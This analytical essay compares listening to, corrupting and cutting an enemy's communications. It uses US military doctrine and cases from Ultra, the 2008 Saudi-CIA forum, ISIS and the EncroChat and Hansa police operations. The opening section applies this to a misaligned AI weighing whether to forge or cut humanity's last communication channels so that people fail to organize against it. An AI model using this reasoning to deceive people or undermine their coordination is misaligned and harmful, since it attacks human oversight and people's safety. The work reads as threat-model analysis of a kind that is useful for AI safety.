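# Exploiting an Adversary's Communications Versus Destroying Them, and What the Precedent Implies for a Misaligned AI

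## The choice between listening, corrupting and cutting

Armed forces and intelligence services that gain access to an enemy's communications can read the messages, add false ones, or stop the messages altogether. This choice comes up in radio warfare, espionage and operations against computer networks. Armies have written rules for it, and commanders have often left an enemy network running because it was more useful to them intact. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject, would face the same choice if it could reach the channels people were using to organize against it.

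Suppose a commander's troops are under artillery fire, and his signals unit has found the radio net (a group of stations that share a frequency) that enemy observers use to direct the guns. The unit's operators understand the traffic, so he can keep listening, or he can jam the net by transmitting on its frequency strongly enough that the gunners no longer hear their observers. According to the U.S. Army's *FM 34-40-7*, a 1992 manual on jamming, timing is the key factor in the decision, because a force cannot intercept a link, take bearings on it and jam it at the same time.

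The Army tells its units to monitor nets that routinely carry useful intelligence, and to jam or shell nets that matter a great deal to the enemy's fighting but carry little or no intelligence. Fire direction nets usually fit the second description, as do the command nets of units already in contact with their enemy. An eavesdropper learns little of lasting use from an order to shell a grid square. Jamming only delays the enemy, often not for long, because the net's operators can change frequency, raise their power, re-establish contact or switch to a less reliable means of communication. It is also risky, since the enemy can locate a jammer from its signal.

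The decision gets harder if the same net also carries other intelligence, such as the position of the enemy's reserves. The U.S. Army classes enemy frequencies that it exploits for intelligence as "guarded" and permits jamming them only when the operational gain outweighs the value of the information lost. Even after deciding to listen, the staff has to keep reviewing whether to go on collecting, start jamming or destroy the transmitter.

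### Definitions

Four terms cover the options, for radio, telephone and computer networks alike.

- Listening is intercepting an adversary's messages while leaving the channel in working order.
- Corrupting is inserting, altering or impersonating messages on a channel that its users still rely on.
- Cutting is making a channel unusable by destruction, jamming, wiping or shutdown.
- Selective cutting is cutting some channels, or cutting for a short time, so as to move traffic to another channel or to block one warning.

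Exploitation here covers both listening and corrupting, because both require the channel to keep working. *An Intelligence Community Perspective on Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation*, a chapter from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, uses the term similarly, to mean using an adversary's systems and networks to support one's own goals. Military definitions often draw the line elsewhere. In the US definitions that the National Academies reproduce, a network attack disrupts, denies, degrades or destroys information or machines, while network exploitation gathers data. A forged order sent over a working network fits neither definition well, because it does more than gather data but works only if the network keeps carrying messages that people believe.

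### What the victim learns

An enemy cannot detect a careful listener. The listener risks discovery when he acts on what he has heard, because an ambush in exactly the right place may make the enemy wonder how the ambushers knew. Intelligence services therefore practise source protection, which means they give up some of the value of listening by limiting their use of intercepted information, so that the enemy does not learn that its messages are being read.

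Corrupting is also invisible for as long as the victim believes the messages. Once he finds a forgery, he learns that someone has been on the line, perhaps for months, and every earlier message becomes doubtful. How much this hurts the attacker depends on what he wanted. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-13.4*, the US manual on military deception, distinguishes deceptions that make an adversary certain, decisive and wrong from deceptions that leave him increasingly unsure of the situation. An attacker who needs the enemy to march to the wrong place must avoid suspicion, but one who is content with confusion can tolerate quite a lot of it, since users who no longer trust a working channel have lost much of its use.

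Cutting is the hardest to hide because users notice that messages have stopped arriving, though they may not know why. Jamming ranges from subtle to obvious, and the U.S. Army warns its operators to confirm that interference is jamming before they try to remedy it. Users who conclude that they are under attack also learn that someone thought this channel worth attacking at this moment. A U.S. Army training lesson lists loss of tactical surprise and the compromise of later jamming among the reasons an enemy might refrain from jamming, along with retaliation and lost intelligence.

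Users who lose or distrust a channel will also look for a fallback channel. For soldiers this may be an alternate frequency or a method that doesn't use radio. The textbook *Tactical Electronic Warfare* gives line and messenger as examples. An attacker who controlled the radio may have no access to the messenger, so driving the users off the radio may leave him unable to read their messages.

An attacker who cuts only some channels can take advantage of the target's move to the others. The Army lesson describes an enemy who jams some of the available nets and intercepts the rest, which now have to carry the important traffic. *FM 34-40-7* describes a variant in which a force jams encrypted communications in the hope that the operators will give up and talk without encryption. The targets know they have lost a channel, but this looks like ordinary jamming, and they may not suspect that the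 attacker meant to push them onto another.

### The ledger

An attacker's decision to spare or cut a network depends on how much the running network is worth to the attacker and how much it is worth to its owners. The obvious gain for the attacker is intelligence, including the intelligence needed to cut the network effectively. Jamming operators have to listen to learn whom to jam, on what frequency and when, so even an attacker who intends to cut a network eventually has a reason to leave it running for a while.

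A listener can also use the network to deceive its owner. The National Academies point out that on a computer network, access that lets an intruder copy a file would let him rewrite it almost as easily, on many systems without leaving evidence. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, an intelligence service plants software in the network of a foreign firm that is bidding for a large contract. The software first sends home confidential details of the bid, and as the deadline approaches it makes small changes to the firm's files so that the final offer compares badly with its rival's. The service had the option of altering the files from the start, and would have lost it by destroying the network.

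The attacker's own side may also depend on the victim's communications. In several of the same scenarios, the stolen files leave over the victim's connections, so the thief needs those connections to work as much as the victim does. The definition of exploitation is broad enough to include an attacker who runs his own communications over the enemy's lines. Of the considerations listed, this one has the least evidence behind it, and the scenarios are invented.

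The drawback of listening is that the enemy can keep coordinating, and the harm this does changes from hour to hour. The U.S. Army considers jamming command nets particularly effective in close operations, when events have forced the enemy off his established plans. Units can follow an existing plan without radios for a time, but they need them to reorganize. Listening may therefore be far more useful than jamming in a quiet week, but far less useful in the first hour of an assault.

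The benefits and risks of listening do not always fall on the same people. The Washington Post's *Dismantling of Saudi-CIA Web site illustrates need for clearer cyberwar policies* (2010) recounts that by early 2008, senior US military officials had become convinced that extremists were using a website to plan attacks on American forces in Iraq. The Saudi government and the CIA had set up the site to uncover plots inside Saudi Arabia. The services that ran it received the intelligence, while the officers believed that soldiers in Iraq bore the risk. The US military shut the site down. In Boston University's *U.S. cyberattacks CIA Web site*, Joseph Wippl, a CIA operations officer for 30 years, called the shutdown tactless towards the Saudis but unsurprising, because in his view the military will always expose a clandestine operation if it thinks American lives are in jeopardy. A decision to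 cut may therefore reflect who had the power to decide rather than how much the intelligence was worth.

### Why the options get in each other's way

An attacker who cuts a channel can no longer listen to it or corrupt it until the enemy rebuilds. Even a partial cut can end listening, since a jammer near a friendly intercept receiver may drown out the traffic the receiver is there to collect. An attacker who listens first can usually still cut the channel later, which favors waiting when the harm from waiting is small. The case for waiting is weaker because access doesn't last forever. Enemies change their codes and equipment, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff list the closing of the window for exploiting a particular conduit among the reasons for ending a deception.

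Corrupting an adversary's communications depends on listening, because a deceiver who hears nothing back does not know whether the lie arrived. US deception planners look for feedback on what information is reaching the target and how the target is responding. They are told to have the critical sources of that feedback taken off the lists of things to attack, along with any enemy intelligence system that has to pick up the false story. If the plan relies on fake radio traffic, for example, the enemy must still be able to intercept it.

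But corrupting a channel also puts listening at risk. If users discover a forgery, they may abandon the channel or guard it more closely, and the attacker may lose the intelligence along with the deception. The Joint Chiefs warn that this exposure can happen even when the deception succeeds, and that allies or neutrals may pick up the false story and act on it.

According to the maxim that the manual calls "Jones' dilemma", deceiving someone gets harder as he has more sources with which to confirm the real situation, and easier as the deceiver manipulates more of those sources. An attacker who controls one channel out of five might therefore cut the other four to make deception through the fifth easier, provided he can reach them and their loss does not make users suspicious of the one that remains.

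People who study computer networks disagree about how far exploiting them is better than destroying them. Lindsay (2025), in *Age of Deception*, argues that widespread trust in cyberspace makes espionage and subversion possible there. If he is right, an attacker who destroys that trust, or the systems people trust, makes his own espionage and subversion harder. Healey (2026), in *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests*, a review of Lindsay's book, accepts much of this for high-end operations by capable states but thinks it explains other operations poorly, because many simple and devastating attacks barely relied on deception. His examples are the denial-of-service attacks that made shopping sites unreachable in 2000 and the self-spreading worms of the years around them. No state was behind any of the worms, and teenagers wrote several of them. Healey prefers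 Daniel Moore's distinction between attacks that happen as an event, like a military strike, and operations that depend on a hidden, lasting presence. Exploitation needs such a presence, but an attacker without the skill or patience for it can still cut communications.

### The question for a misaligned AI

Suppose people have lost most of their infrastructure and all but a few communication channels, and are trying to organize. They need to find out who is left and where supplies are, agree on a plan, and carry it out together. A misaligned AI aims to make the effort fail and can reach at least some of the remaining channels. Would corrupting those channels or cutting them better serve its goals?

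Having few channels gives the AI more reason both to corrupt them and to cut them. People with two working links have little to check a forged message against, and they cannot easily give up a link just because they distrust it. There are also fewer links to cut, and a successful cut might be decisive. The choice depends heavily on details that the description leaves open, such as whether the AI still needs human communications for its own purposes, whether the people have a fallback it cannot reach, and how much it loses if they discover its presence.

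It is also uncertain how well human experience applies to AI. Healey quotes Lindsay, who thinks artificial intelligence is unlikely to change the old patterns of deception because technology did not create them. Healey is less sure, and asks whether anyone can count on deception working as it always has when most of the participants are nonhuman.

No misaligned AI has had to choose what to do with a population's last few communication channels, so the evidence has to come from similar situations. Military doctrine sets out what staffs should consider, which may differ from what they do under pressure. Wartime cases show real choices, but human organizations made them, and the record overrepresents destruction because everyone sees a network go down, while a service that reads one successfully has good reason to keep that secret for decades. Mathematical models can be used to compare the harm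 from missing messages with the harm from false ones, given assumptions about how people respond to each. Statistical studies of phone and internet access in conflict measure how violence or protest changed when coverage did, mostly in places where people could still meet, travel and use other media. Tests and incidents involving AI systems offer the closest match to the attacker, but they take place in a world whose communications are largely intact.

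The motives differ too. An army that spares an enemy network usually expects a long war in which it will need the intelligence, and it loses soldiers while it waits. An AI might have much less to learn from the people whose messages it was reading, and no soldiers to lose.

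## What military doctrine requires before a network is attacked

The US armed forces have written rules for deciding whether to attack a network that their own side may be reading. The rules for radio rely on a list of frequencies that units must not jam. For operations against computer networks, planners must assess how much intelligence could be lost. Both sets of rules leave the decision to military commanders. In Iraq and in the campaign against ISIS, commanders and intelligence agencies disagreed about whether to attack.

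### The restricted frequency list

A jammer can block any receiver in range that is tuned to its frequency, including those on its own side. US forces therefore keep a joint restricted frequency list. Each entry covers a frequency, an area and a period of time. *The Joint Restricted Frequency List*, an appendix to the Army field manual FM 24-2, describes the list as a tool for minimizing conflicts between friendly transmitters and friendly jammers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020) sorts the entries into three classes.

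- Taboo frequencies are friendly frequencies so important that friendly forces must never deliberately jam them. They include international distress and safety frequencies.
- Protected frequencies are friendly frequencies in use for a particular operation. Jamming units keep off them for a set time, so that they do not block them by accident while attacking the enemy.
- Guarded frequencies are the enemy frequencies, mentioned earlier, that friendly forces are exploiting for intelligence during a set period.

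Listing a frequency as taboo or protected stops a force from jamming its own communications. A guarded listing covers an adversary's frequency that the force is listening to, but only until the commander decides that jamming it is worth more than continuing to listen.

The intelligence staff proposes frequencies to guard, and a frequency management office combines its proposals with those of the operations and communications staffs. The list is supposed to contain only the minimum number of frequencies the force needs to achieve its objectives, so collectors cannot reserve every enemy net they can hear. Staffs draw it up before an operation and keep revising it. An intercept team that finds a valuable net during a battle may not be able to wait for the next revision, and the Joint Chiefs provide a faster procedure for urgent requests.

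Suppose an intercept team is reading an enemy supply net, and a battalion about to attack wants the net jammed. The intelligence staff has listed the net as guarded, which restricts jamming it. A staff section, the joint electromagnetic spectrum operations cell, works out with the intelligence staff what the force would lose by jamming and sends a recommendation to the head of operations. The officer with authority over the force's use of the spectrum, usually the head of operations, can then lift the restriction if the benefit of jamming exceeds the "immediate criticality" of the information to friendly forces.

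Taken literally, that wording favors jamming, because a test of immediate importance gives little weight to what a net might reveal next month. Much intelligence becomes useful late, as it did with the courier who led American intelligence to Osama bin Laden. A careful officer would presumably think further ahead, but the text does not require it.

The self-protection of friendly forces is exempt from this weighing because, according to the Joint Chiefs, it has priority over all controls on the spectrum. Their examples of self-protection jammers include devices that stop radio signals from setting off roadside bombs. A convoy using one does not have to find out first whether someone is listening on the same frequency.

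### When an attack produces intelligence

The rule for guarded frequencies assumes that jamming and listening conflict, which they usually do, but the same manual describes ways an attack can add to what a force learns. Interfering with an enemy system may provoke its operators into a response that reveals how the system works. Jamming can also be a form of selective cutting, "herding" an enemy onto systems that are easier to exploit.

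A proper assessment therefore has to count both the intelligence that jamming would lose and the intelligence it might gain. Jamming a guarded net loses whatever that net carried, but if its users move to a less protected one, the listener may end up better off, provided he has receivers ready there. Other drawbacks of jamming, such as retaliation, could still lead a commander to leave a net alone even if it yielded no intelligence.

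No single rule covers corrupting an enemy's communications. The Joint Chiefs count deception, including false inputs to voice communications and data links, among the effects of electronic attack, alongside destroying, degrading and disrupting. A forged message to an enemy radio operator can therefore fall under the same requirement as jamming to weigh intelligence gain and loss. False messages aimed at senior decision makers usually fall under military deception or influence operations instead, which need different legal authority.

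Deception also makes the frequency list harder to manage. Other units must not jam the frequencies that carry fake traffic, but an entry explaining why would expose the plan to everyone who uses the list. Planners therefore have to enter those frequencies in the databases without revealing that they are part of a deception.

### The assessment for computer networks

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyberspace Operations* (2018) requires an intelligence gain/loss assessment "to the maximum extent practicable" before maneuver or fires in adversary or third-party cyberspace. Fires are attacks intended to create a specific effect on a target. Maneuver includes gaining access to someone else's machines and preparing them for later use. The document requires the assessment because either activity could expose intelligence sources and methods.

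The requirement covers maneuver, so it applies to some eavesdropping as well as to attacks. A military team that breaks into a server to read its files may alert the owners, who then search the machine and find a second intruder from an allied intelligence service. The second service loses its access even though nobody attacked the server. A commander may not know who else is in a network, and the Joint Chiefs note that the number of other government agencies and foreign partners operating in cyberspace complicates the assessment.

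Commanders also use the assessment to weigh the risks of a cyberspace operation against reaching the same objective by other methods. If either a bomb or a network attack would silence a headquarters, a commander might prefer the bomb for intelligence reasons if it would avoid revealing that anyone had been inside the headquarters' computers.

Several other parts of the manual affect the calculation:

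- Collecting information from a machine may take less access than disabling it, and developing access can take a long time. A listener may therefore find that he cannot cut the network at the moment he wants to.
- An attack that relies on a technical vulnerability may reveal how the tool works and spoil it for later missions. This is a loss even when the target itself held no intelligence.
- Effects that the attacker can reverse may carry less risk of discovery or retaliation than those he cannot call back. A temporary shutdown may therefore be easier to justify than wiping the machines.

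The same reasoning applies to intruders in American military networks. The Joint Chiefs suggest that, if circumstances allow, gain/loss considerations may favor carefully observing an intruder while limiting his movement, rather than expelling him at once. The defender accepts some risk to his network to learn what the intruder wants and how he works. He can usually limit the damage because he controls the machines, whereas an eavesdropper on an enemy's command net cannot control what the enemy does next.

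The manuals differ in how strictly they bind commanders. The 2018 cyberspace manual is authoritative, and commanders must follow it except in circumstances they judge exceptional. The 2020 spectrum manual calls itself official advice and puts the commander's judgment first in all situations. Under either manual, a commander could skip a long assessment when time is short. The Joint Chiefs revised the cyberspace manual in 2022 and may have changed the wording of the requirement, but the new edition does not appear to be public.

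### Intelligence and warfighting authorities

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Electronic Warfare* (2012), which the 2020 spectrum manual replaced, distinguishes intelligence work from fighting by who tasks or controls a receiver, what it is meant to provide and for what purpose. The equipment often doesn't settle the question, because one receiver can simultaneously serve an operational commander who needs to know where the guns are and an intelligence agency studying the enemy's communications. The two activities run under different authorities even when the same operator does both.

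A commander who controls the receiver gets its information and also suffers from losing it, so he has every reason to weigh the two honestly. This is harder when a unit wants to attack a network that an outside agency is reading, because the benefits and risks of listening then fall on different people. US military forces and intelligence agencies also operate under different laws and have different rules for informing Congress. An argument over whether to cut a network can thus become an argument over whose operation it is.

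### The forum that the CIA wanted to keep

This happened in 2008 with the Saudi-CIA web forum described earlier. According to the Washington Post, which relied largely on anonymous former officials, Saudi intelligence had used the forum to round up some extremists before they could strike. But Saudi fighters were also crossing into Iraq to attack American troops, and General Ray Odierno, a senior US commander there, asked for the site to be shut down.

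Officials from the Defense and Justice departments, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Council debated the request. The CIA argued that closing the site would mean losing a significant amount of intelligence. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, sided with the military and called the operation a legitimate defense of American troops. Its director, Keith Alexander, also commanded the military's network warfare unit.

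The group argued about authority too. The government would have to notify the congressional intelligence committees if the shutdown was a covert action, but not if it was a traditional military activity. One Pentagon official doubted that the military had the authority to carry out the shutdown. The group also considered possible damage to other networks, which most members expected to be limited.

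The military won, and its specialists dismantled the forum, disrupting more than 300 other servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. Some Saudi officials had known in advance, but several princes were furious at losing the site. A US counterterrorism official told the Post that the CIA had expected to lose intelligence, damage its relations with partner services and see the extremists move to other sites, and that all three happened.

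That official was defending the CIA, and the account contains no comparable tally of what the shutdown achieved. If it prevented attacks in Iraq, no record shows whose lives it saved. The case therefore does not establish that the CIA was right, but it does show that senior officials can go through something close to the weighing that doctrine asks for and still badly underestimate the side effects. The extremists' move to other sites limited the benefit of the shutdown, because they could still talk to each other, and limited the CIA's loss to having to find them again.

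### The campaign against ISIS

Eight years later, the military's stated aim was to cut the enemy's communications. At a February 2016 news conference quoted in the Joint Chiefs' cyberspace manual, their chairman, General Joseph Dunford, said that US forces were trying to isolate ISIS physically and virtually and to limit its members' ability to communicate with each other. He did not want to say much more, because he wanted to surprise the group. He expected American operations to cause some of its trouble and ordinary IT failures to cause some. An enemy that cannot tell the two apart may take longer to realize it is under attack.

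The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the US military's Cyber Command had obtained passwords to the group's administrator accounts. It used them to delete material such as battlefield videos and to lock out the group's propaganda specialists. It could also have used the passwords to read the accounts for as long as the administrators failed to notice. By changing the passwords, Cyber Command gave up that opportunity and revealed the intrusion to the account holders.

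Some of the material was stored on servers in other countries, including US allies, and officials argued about whether to warn those governments first. The CIA, the FBI and the State Department worried about losing the allies' cooperation. The CIA had complained of this harm, among others, in 2008, though the new dispute was more about notifying the allies than about the intelligence in the accounts.

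Ash Carter, then defense secretary, thought the intelligence agencies had been too protective. In *A Lasting Defeat* (2017), his account of the campaign, he wrote that when Cyber Command produced something useful, the agencies tended to delay it or try to prevent its use because it might hinder collection. He would have understood this if they had been supplying a steady stream of actionable intelligence, but in his view they were not. His complaint is evidence that the agencies could delay an attack the Pentagon wanted, but weaker evidence that they were wrong to do so, because they may have valued intelligence that had no immediate use in the fighting.

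American officials were also reportedly reluctant to cut off Syria's entire internet. One possible reason is the intelligence they would have lost, but civilians, aid workers and the group's opponents used the same connections. The Joint Chiefs warn that on shared networks the effects of an attack can spread through links the planner did not know about. Orders may restrict operations to those likely to cause little or no collateral damage, and even those must be proportionate under the law of war. These restrictions apply separately from the gain/loss assessment, so the decision to leave Syria's internet running is weak evidence of how much Washington valued monitoring it.

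### Who has the stronger voice

On paper, commanders decide whether to attack a network that is also a source of intelligence. The intelligence staff proposes frequencies to guard from jamming, but an operational authority can lift the restriction. In cyberspace, the Joint Chiefs require military units to coordinate with the intelligence community whenever they try to gain access to a target, partly to bring out concerns about lost intelligence. This gives the agencies early warning and a chance to object, but not a veto.

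An agency can gain a good deal by objecting, because disputes that reach several departments take time and the network keeps running while officials argue. Carter's complaint suggests that delay worked against Cyber Command in at least some cases. The CIA's objections failed in 2008, when commanders could point to American soldiers they believed were in danger. The prospect of useful intelligence does not seem to be enough when a commander says that his troops are being killed. Two disputes, known mostly from the accounts of people who took part, are too little evidence to conclude that collectors win whenever the danger is less immediate.

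Neither manual's unclassified text says that exploitation is usually better than attack, or gives a figure for how much intelligence would justify leaving an enemy network alone. The cyberspace manual has a classified appendix on planning, which may go further. The armed forces do not publish their completed assessments, so outsiders cannot count how often they chose to keep listening. The requirement itself suggests that attacks threatened valuable intelligence often enough for the Joint Chiefs to want a check. The evidence of how commanders weighed the two comes from cases that later became public.

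## Networks left running so that they could be read

The fullest record of a country listening to its enemy for years comes from the Second World War. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read much of the enciphered radio traffic of Germany and Italy, and the Allies called this intelligence Ultra. From the summer of 1941, British commanders used it to learn when supply ships would leave Europe for the German and Italian armies in North Africa. The British sank many of those ships, but the Axis continued to trust its ciphers.

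Listening to an enemy is useful only if the listener can get access to the messages, read them before they go out of date, and send forces to act on what he learns. He also needs a cover story that gives the enemy another explanation for what happened. The British had trouble with each of these steps at some point in the Mediterranean.

### The convoys to North Africa

Britain lost most of its access to Italian naval messages in 1940, when Italy changed its ciphers. It regained access partly because the Germans wrongly suspected the Italian codes and persuaded Italy to adopt a new cipher machine, according to Stille (1994), in *The Influence of British Operational Intelligence on the War at Sea*, a US Naval War College paper. Bletchley Park broke the new cipher, C38m, in June 1941. The Italians used it for messages about Mediterranean shipping, and decrypts rose from 600 in July 1941 to 4,000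 in July 1942, according to Hinsley (1992), in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*. Hinsley worked at Bletchley Park during the war and later became the official historian of British intelligence.

Speed mattered as much as access. When the German commander Erwin Rommel attacked at Gazala in May 1942, Bletchley was taking at least a week to decrypt his army's messages, which were enciphered on Enigma, the main German cipher machine. That was too slow to help soldiers during a battle. From June the average delay was 24 hours.

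The break also changed how the British looked for ships. Hammond's *Air Power and the British Anti-Shipping Campaign in the Mediterranean, 1940-1944* describes how aircraft that had swept the sea for possible targets could now go after particular vessels. Force K, a group of cruisers and destroyers at Malta, worked in a similar way in late 1941. The admiral at Malta received the decrypts and turned them into ordinary orders for Force K's commander. An aircraft flew out and sighted the convoy, and the warships sailed to intercept it. The British learned from later Italian messages what they had sunk.

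Axis losses on the crossing rose sharply, though the available figures use different measures.

| Period | British position | Lost on the way to North Africa | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–December 1940 | Few forces at Malta, poor intelligence after the cipher change | Under 2% of shipping tonnage | Stille |
| June–October 1941 | C38m broken in June | 16% of cargo | Stille |
| November 1941 | C38m readable, Force K at Malta | 62% of cargo | Stille |
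| Second half of August 1942 | C38m readable, Malta resupplied | 33% of cargo and 41% of fuel | Hinsley |
| October 1942 | C38m readable, heavier attacks | 45% of cargo | Hinsley |

Of the 43 ships that Italy sent to Africa between 18 November and 13 December 1941, 14 arrived, 16 sank and the rest turned back, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Four Victories*. Failed deliveries could severely affect the fighting on land. Before his offensive of 31 August 1942, Rommel received 100 of the 2,400 tons of fuel he had been promised, and Stille thinks the shortage limited him to a frontal assault.

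Ultra was only one cause of Italy's shipping losses. In the same months of 1941, the British sent more aircraft to the Mediterranean, fitted some of them with radar and gave the campaign a higher priority. An Italian historian whom Stille cites conservatively attributed the loss of 86 merchant ships directly to Ultra, while Italy lost 565 in all between 1940 and 1943.

The sinkings of 1941 also drove the Germans to send more aircraft and submarines to the Mediterranean, and their bombers made Malta's airfields almost unusable. In February and March 1942 large convoys reached Tripoli unharmed. Hammond counts 11 merchant ships sunk in the first half of 1942, as many as aircraft had sunk in August 1941 alone. Hammond and Stille both see Malta's weakness as the main problem, but Hammond puts part of the blame on thin intelligence, while Stille holds that the British were still reading C38m and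 lacked the forces to use it.

Intercepted messages seem to help most when a side is strong enough to act on them but too weak to win easily without them. The London Review of Books' *Ultra and Mediterranean Strategy 1941-1945* points out that a small amount of Ultra intelligence helped the outnumbered General Auchinleck keep Rommel out of Cairo in the summer of 1942. By the autumn Ultra was plentiful, but it had little influence on the second battle of Alamein because General Montgomery's army was so much stronger than Rommel's.

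The British would probably not have done better by jamming the shipping messages, because the Italians could have sent sailing orders by landline or courier, and the British would have had to go back to searching the sea.

### Hiding the source

Sinking so many ships in the right places might have revealed to the Axis that its ciphers were unsafe. In a Cambridge talk, *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1993) described the standard precaution. Before the British attacked a ship, one of their aircraft or submarines had to sight it and send a signal that the enemy would intercept. The crew did not know that commanders had sent them there because of a decrypt. Hinsley recalled that the Axis therefore believed the British had 400 submarines when they had 25, and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta when they had three aircraft there. These figures are spoken recollections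 and may be inexact.

The rule limited what the British could attack. If seventeen ships were at sea, commanders had to choose which five to attack first and arrange a sighting of each before attacking any of them. Some ships probably got through because no aircraft was free to stage a sighting. Their number is hard to estimate because other ships escaped when the British had too few bombers or missed.

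Source protection could also endanger the listener's own forces. On 19 December 1941 Force K ran into an Italian minefield and ceased to be effective. Ultra had revealed Italian minelaying, but nobody told Force K, whose commander was not cleared to receive the information. Stille thinks the British may have lost the squadron because of this. The rules also forbade anyone who knew about Ultra to risk capture, which made it awkward to brief officers going into combat.

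Secrecy also limited what the British shared with their allies. They sent the Soviet Union summaries of German plans and pretended the information came from well-placed German officers through Switzerland. Churchill wanted to send more, but the officials in charge of Ultra resisted because they knew the Germans were reading Soviet ciphers, so anything Moscow repeated by radio might reach Berlin.

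In the Atlantic, the British first used Ultra to avoid the enemy. After Bletchley broke the German navy's Enigma in June 1941, the Admiralty routed merchant convoys around the waiting U-boats. Sinkings fell from an average of 282,000 tons a month from March through June to 120,000 in the second half of the year. Rerouting left no attack to explain, but an attentive German could notice that more U-boats were finding fewer convoys. The British therefore spread a rumor about radar that could find submerged U-boats from hundreds of miles away. When the Germans held an inquiry, their cipher specialists insisted that Enigma was safe, and the Germans came to suspect the radar instead.

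The Germans made a similar mistake in Tunisia. HistoryNet reproduces a decrypted report in which a German air command concluded that someone had betrayed the course of two convoys. The Germans preferred to blame traitors in the Italian high command rather than doubt their own ciphers.

Keeping the secret did not guarantee lasting access. In February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats began using a more complex version of Enigma, whose messages Bletchley could not read until December. When the U-boats returned to the convoy routes that autumn, Allied losses rose steeply.

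### Was Coventry sacrificed?

On the night of 14 November 1940, German bombers devastated the English city of Coventry and killed 507 civilians. A popular myth holds that Winston Churchill knew the target from Enigma messages and let the city burn so that the Germans would not suspect their ciphers had been broken. In *Churchill let Coventry burn to protect his secret intelligence*, McIver (2002) traces the myth to books by F. W. Winterbotham, Anthony Cave Brown and William Stevenson.

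The Air Ministry's papers do not support the claim that Churchill let Coventry be bombed to protect his source of intelligence. According to Gilbert (2008), Churchill's official biographer, decrypts of 12 November revealed that a major raid called Moonlight Sonata was coming. Air intelligence listed five possible targets, all in or around London or in the southeast. A captured German pilot had named Coventry and Birmingham as the targets of a coming raid, but analysts doubted him because later information pointed to London. On the afternoon of the 14th, Churchill was leaving for the country when he read a new intelligence message. He turned his car around, telling his secretary that he would not spend a quiet night away while the capital was under attack. He later waited on the Air Ministry roof for the bombers, but they did not come.

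Gilbert slightly overstates the case when he writes that the decrypts gave no clue to the destination. The International Churchill Society notes that early on 12 November R. V. Jones, a scientist in British intelligence, received a decrypt that mentioned a raid on Coventry, Wolverhampton and Birmingham. Nothing in the message connected it with Moonlight Sonata, and nobody made the connection. Winterbotham claimed to have telephoned a warning to Downing Street on the afternoon of the raid, but Jones, who received the same decrypts, said no such message existed.

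Once the radio beams that guided the German bombers pointed to Coventry, the authorities sent fire engines from the surrounding towns, kept fighters over the city and bombed the airfields they expected the attackers to use. The beams gave the British a reason to act that did not involve Enigma, so they did not need to hold back to protect it. Gilbert and the society are sympathetic to Churchill, but their case rests on official files and the accounts of people who were there. Hinsley also found no substance in claims that Ultra was useful during the Blitz, the German bombing campaign of 1940 and 1941.

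So Coventry is poor evidence that leaders sacrifice cities to protect a source. It does show that a listener can intercept a message and still not understand what it is about.

### Following bin Laden's courier

A listener may also leave a channel open because it leads to a particular person. The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Warriors and Cyber Spies Struggle to Strike Balance*, an opinion column, gives the example of Osama bin Laden's courier, known as Abu Ahmed al-Kuwaiti. The CIA learned his family name in 2005 but could not find him. The NSA then began intercepting calls and emails between his relatives in the Middle East and people in Pakistan. Pakistani officers spotted him driving in Peshawar in 2009, and a year later he unknowingly led them to a walled compound in Abbottabad. American forces raided it on 2 May 2011 and killed bin Laden.

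The column argues that US officials must have considered seizing the courier or killing him with a drone, and chose to follow him instead. It cites no document recording that choice. The reasoning is plausible, though, because the courier's disappearance might have warned bin Laden to move, and an interrogation might have produced nothing. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, a senior al-Qaeda prisoner, had denied knowing the courier.

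The drawback was that bin Laden could keep sending messages to his organization while the Americans watched. It is unclear whether any attack depended on those messages. The column describes the benefit as far greater than the risk, a judgment that is easier to make after a successful raid. The judgment also concerns an unusual channel, because finding the one person at its far end was worth more than all the messages it carried.

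### Criminal networks that the police read

Police forces have faced the same choice with criminals' phones and online markets. They eventually have to end the operation to make arrests and present evidence in court, so the secret comes out much sooner than Ultra did.

EncroChat sold encrypted phones that were popular with organized criminals. French and Dutch investigators got into the system in 2020, and police read its users' messages for more than two months. That June the company discovered the intrusion and told its customers to throw their phones away. Europol, the EU's police agency, reported in 2023 that investigators had analyzed over 115 million conversations by an estimated 60,000 users. It counted 6,558 arrests and close to €900 million in seized or frozen assets.

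The FBI went further and secretly ran a phone service called ANOM. Criminals paid for the phones, and the system sent the police a copy of each message. When Europol and the FBI announced the operation in June 2021, they said that more than 300 criminal groups had used over 12,000 devices, and that police had reviewed 27 million messages and made more than 800 arrests. ANOM had grown quickly that spring, after the authorities broke up a rival service called Sky, which pushed some of Sky's users onto ANOM.

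Dutch police did something similar with Hansa, an online market for illegal drugs. They took it over on 20 June 2017 and ran it for a month while posing as its administrators. In early July, American authorities shut down AlphaBay, a much larger market, without announcing it. AlphaBay's users went looking for a replacement, and Europol reported an eightfold rise in new Hansa members. The police collected the delivery addresses of thousands of buyers, then closed the site on 20 July and announced the operation. Besides listening, they had to impersonate people whom the users trusted.

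All of these operations let crimes go ahead. Wired reported in 2018 that about 27,000 transactions took place on Hansa under police control, though the police banned sales of fentanyl, an especially dangerous opioid. Dutch officers told the magazine that the transactions would have happened anyway on some other market. That argument has some force, since AlphaBay's customers moved to a new market within days. But many of them moved to Hansa, which was available because the police kept it running.

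Britain's National Crime Agency said it had acted on more than 200 threats to life during the EncroChat operation. A police force that reads about a planned killing can warn the victim or find a pretext to stop the killer's car, much as the British sent an aircraft to find a convoy. It can do this only for plots it notices in time, and every unexplained intervention makes users more likely to suspect their phones. The published totals do not show how many crimes planned on the phones went ahead in the meantime, or what the police would have achieved by shutting the services down at once.

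### What exposure did to trust

The Hansa operation was also meant to make dealers distrust any market they might move to next. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organization, tested whether it did by looking for the same vendors on other markets. Most vendors who fled AlphaBay soon turned up elsewhere, but most from Hansa either did not or had changed their online identities so thoroughly that the researchers could not recognize them. TNO called these results the first signs of a police intervention that could change the game.

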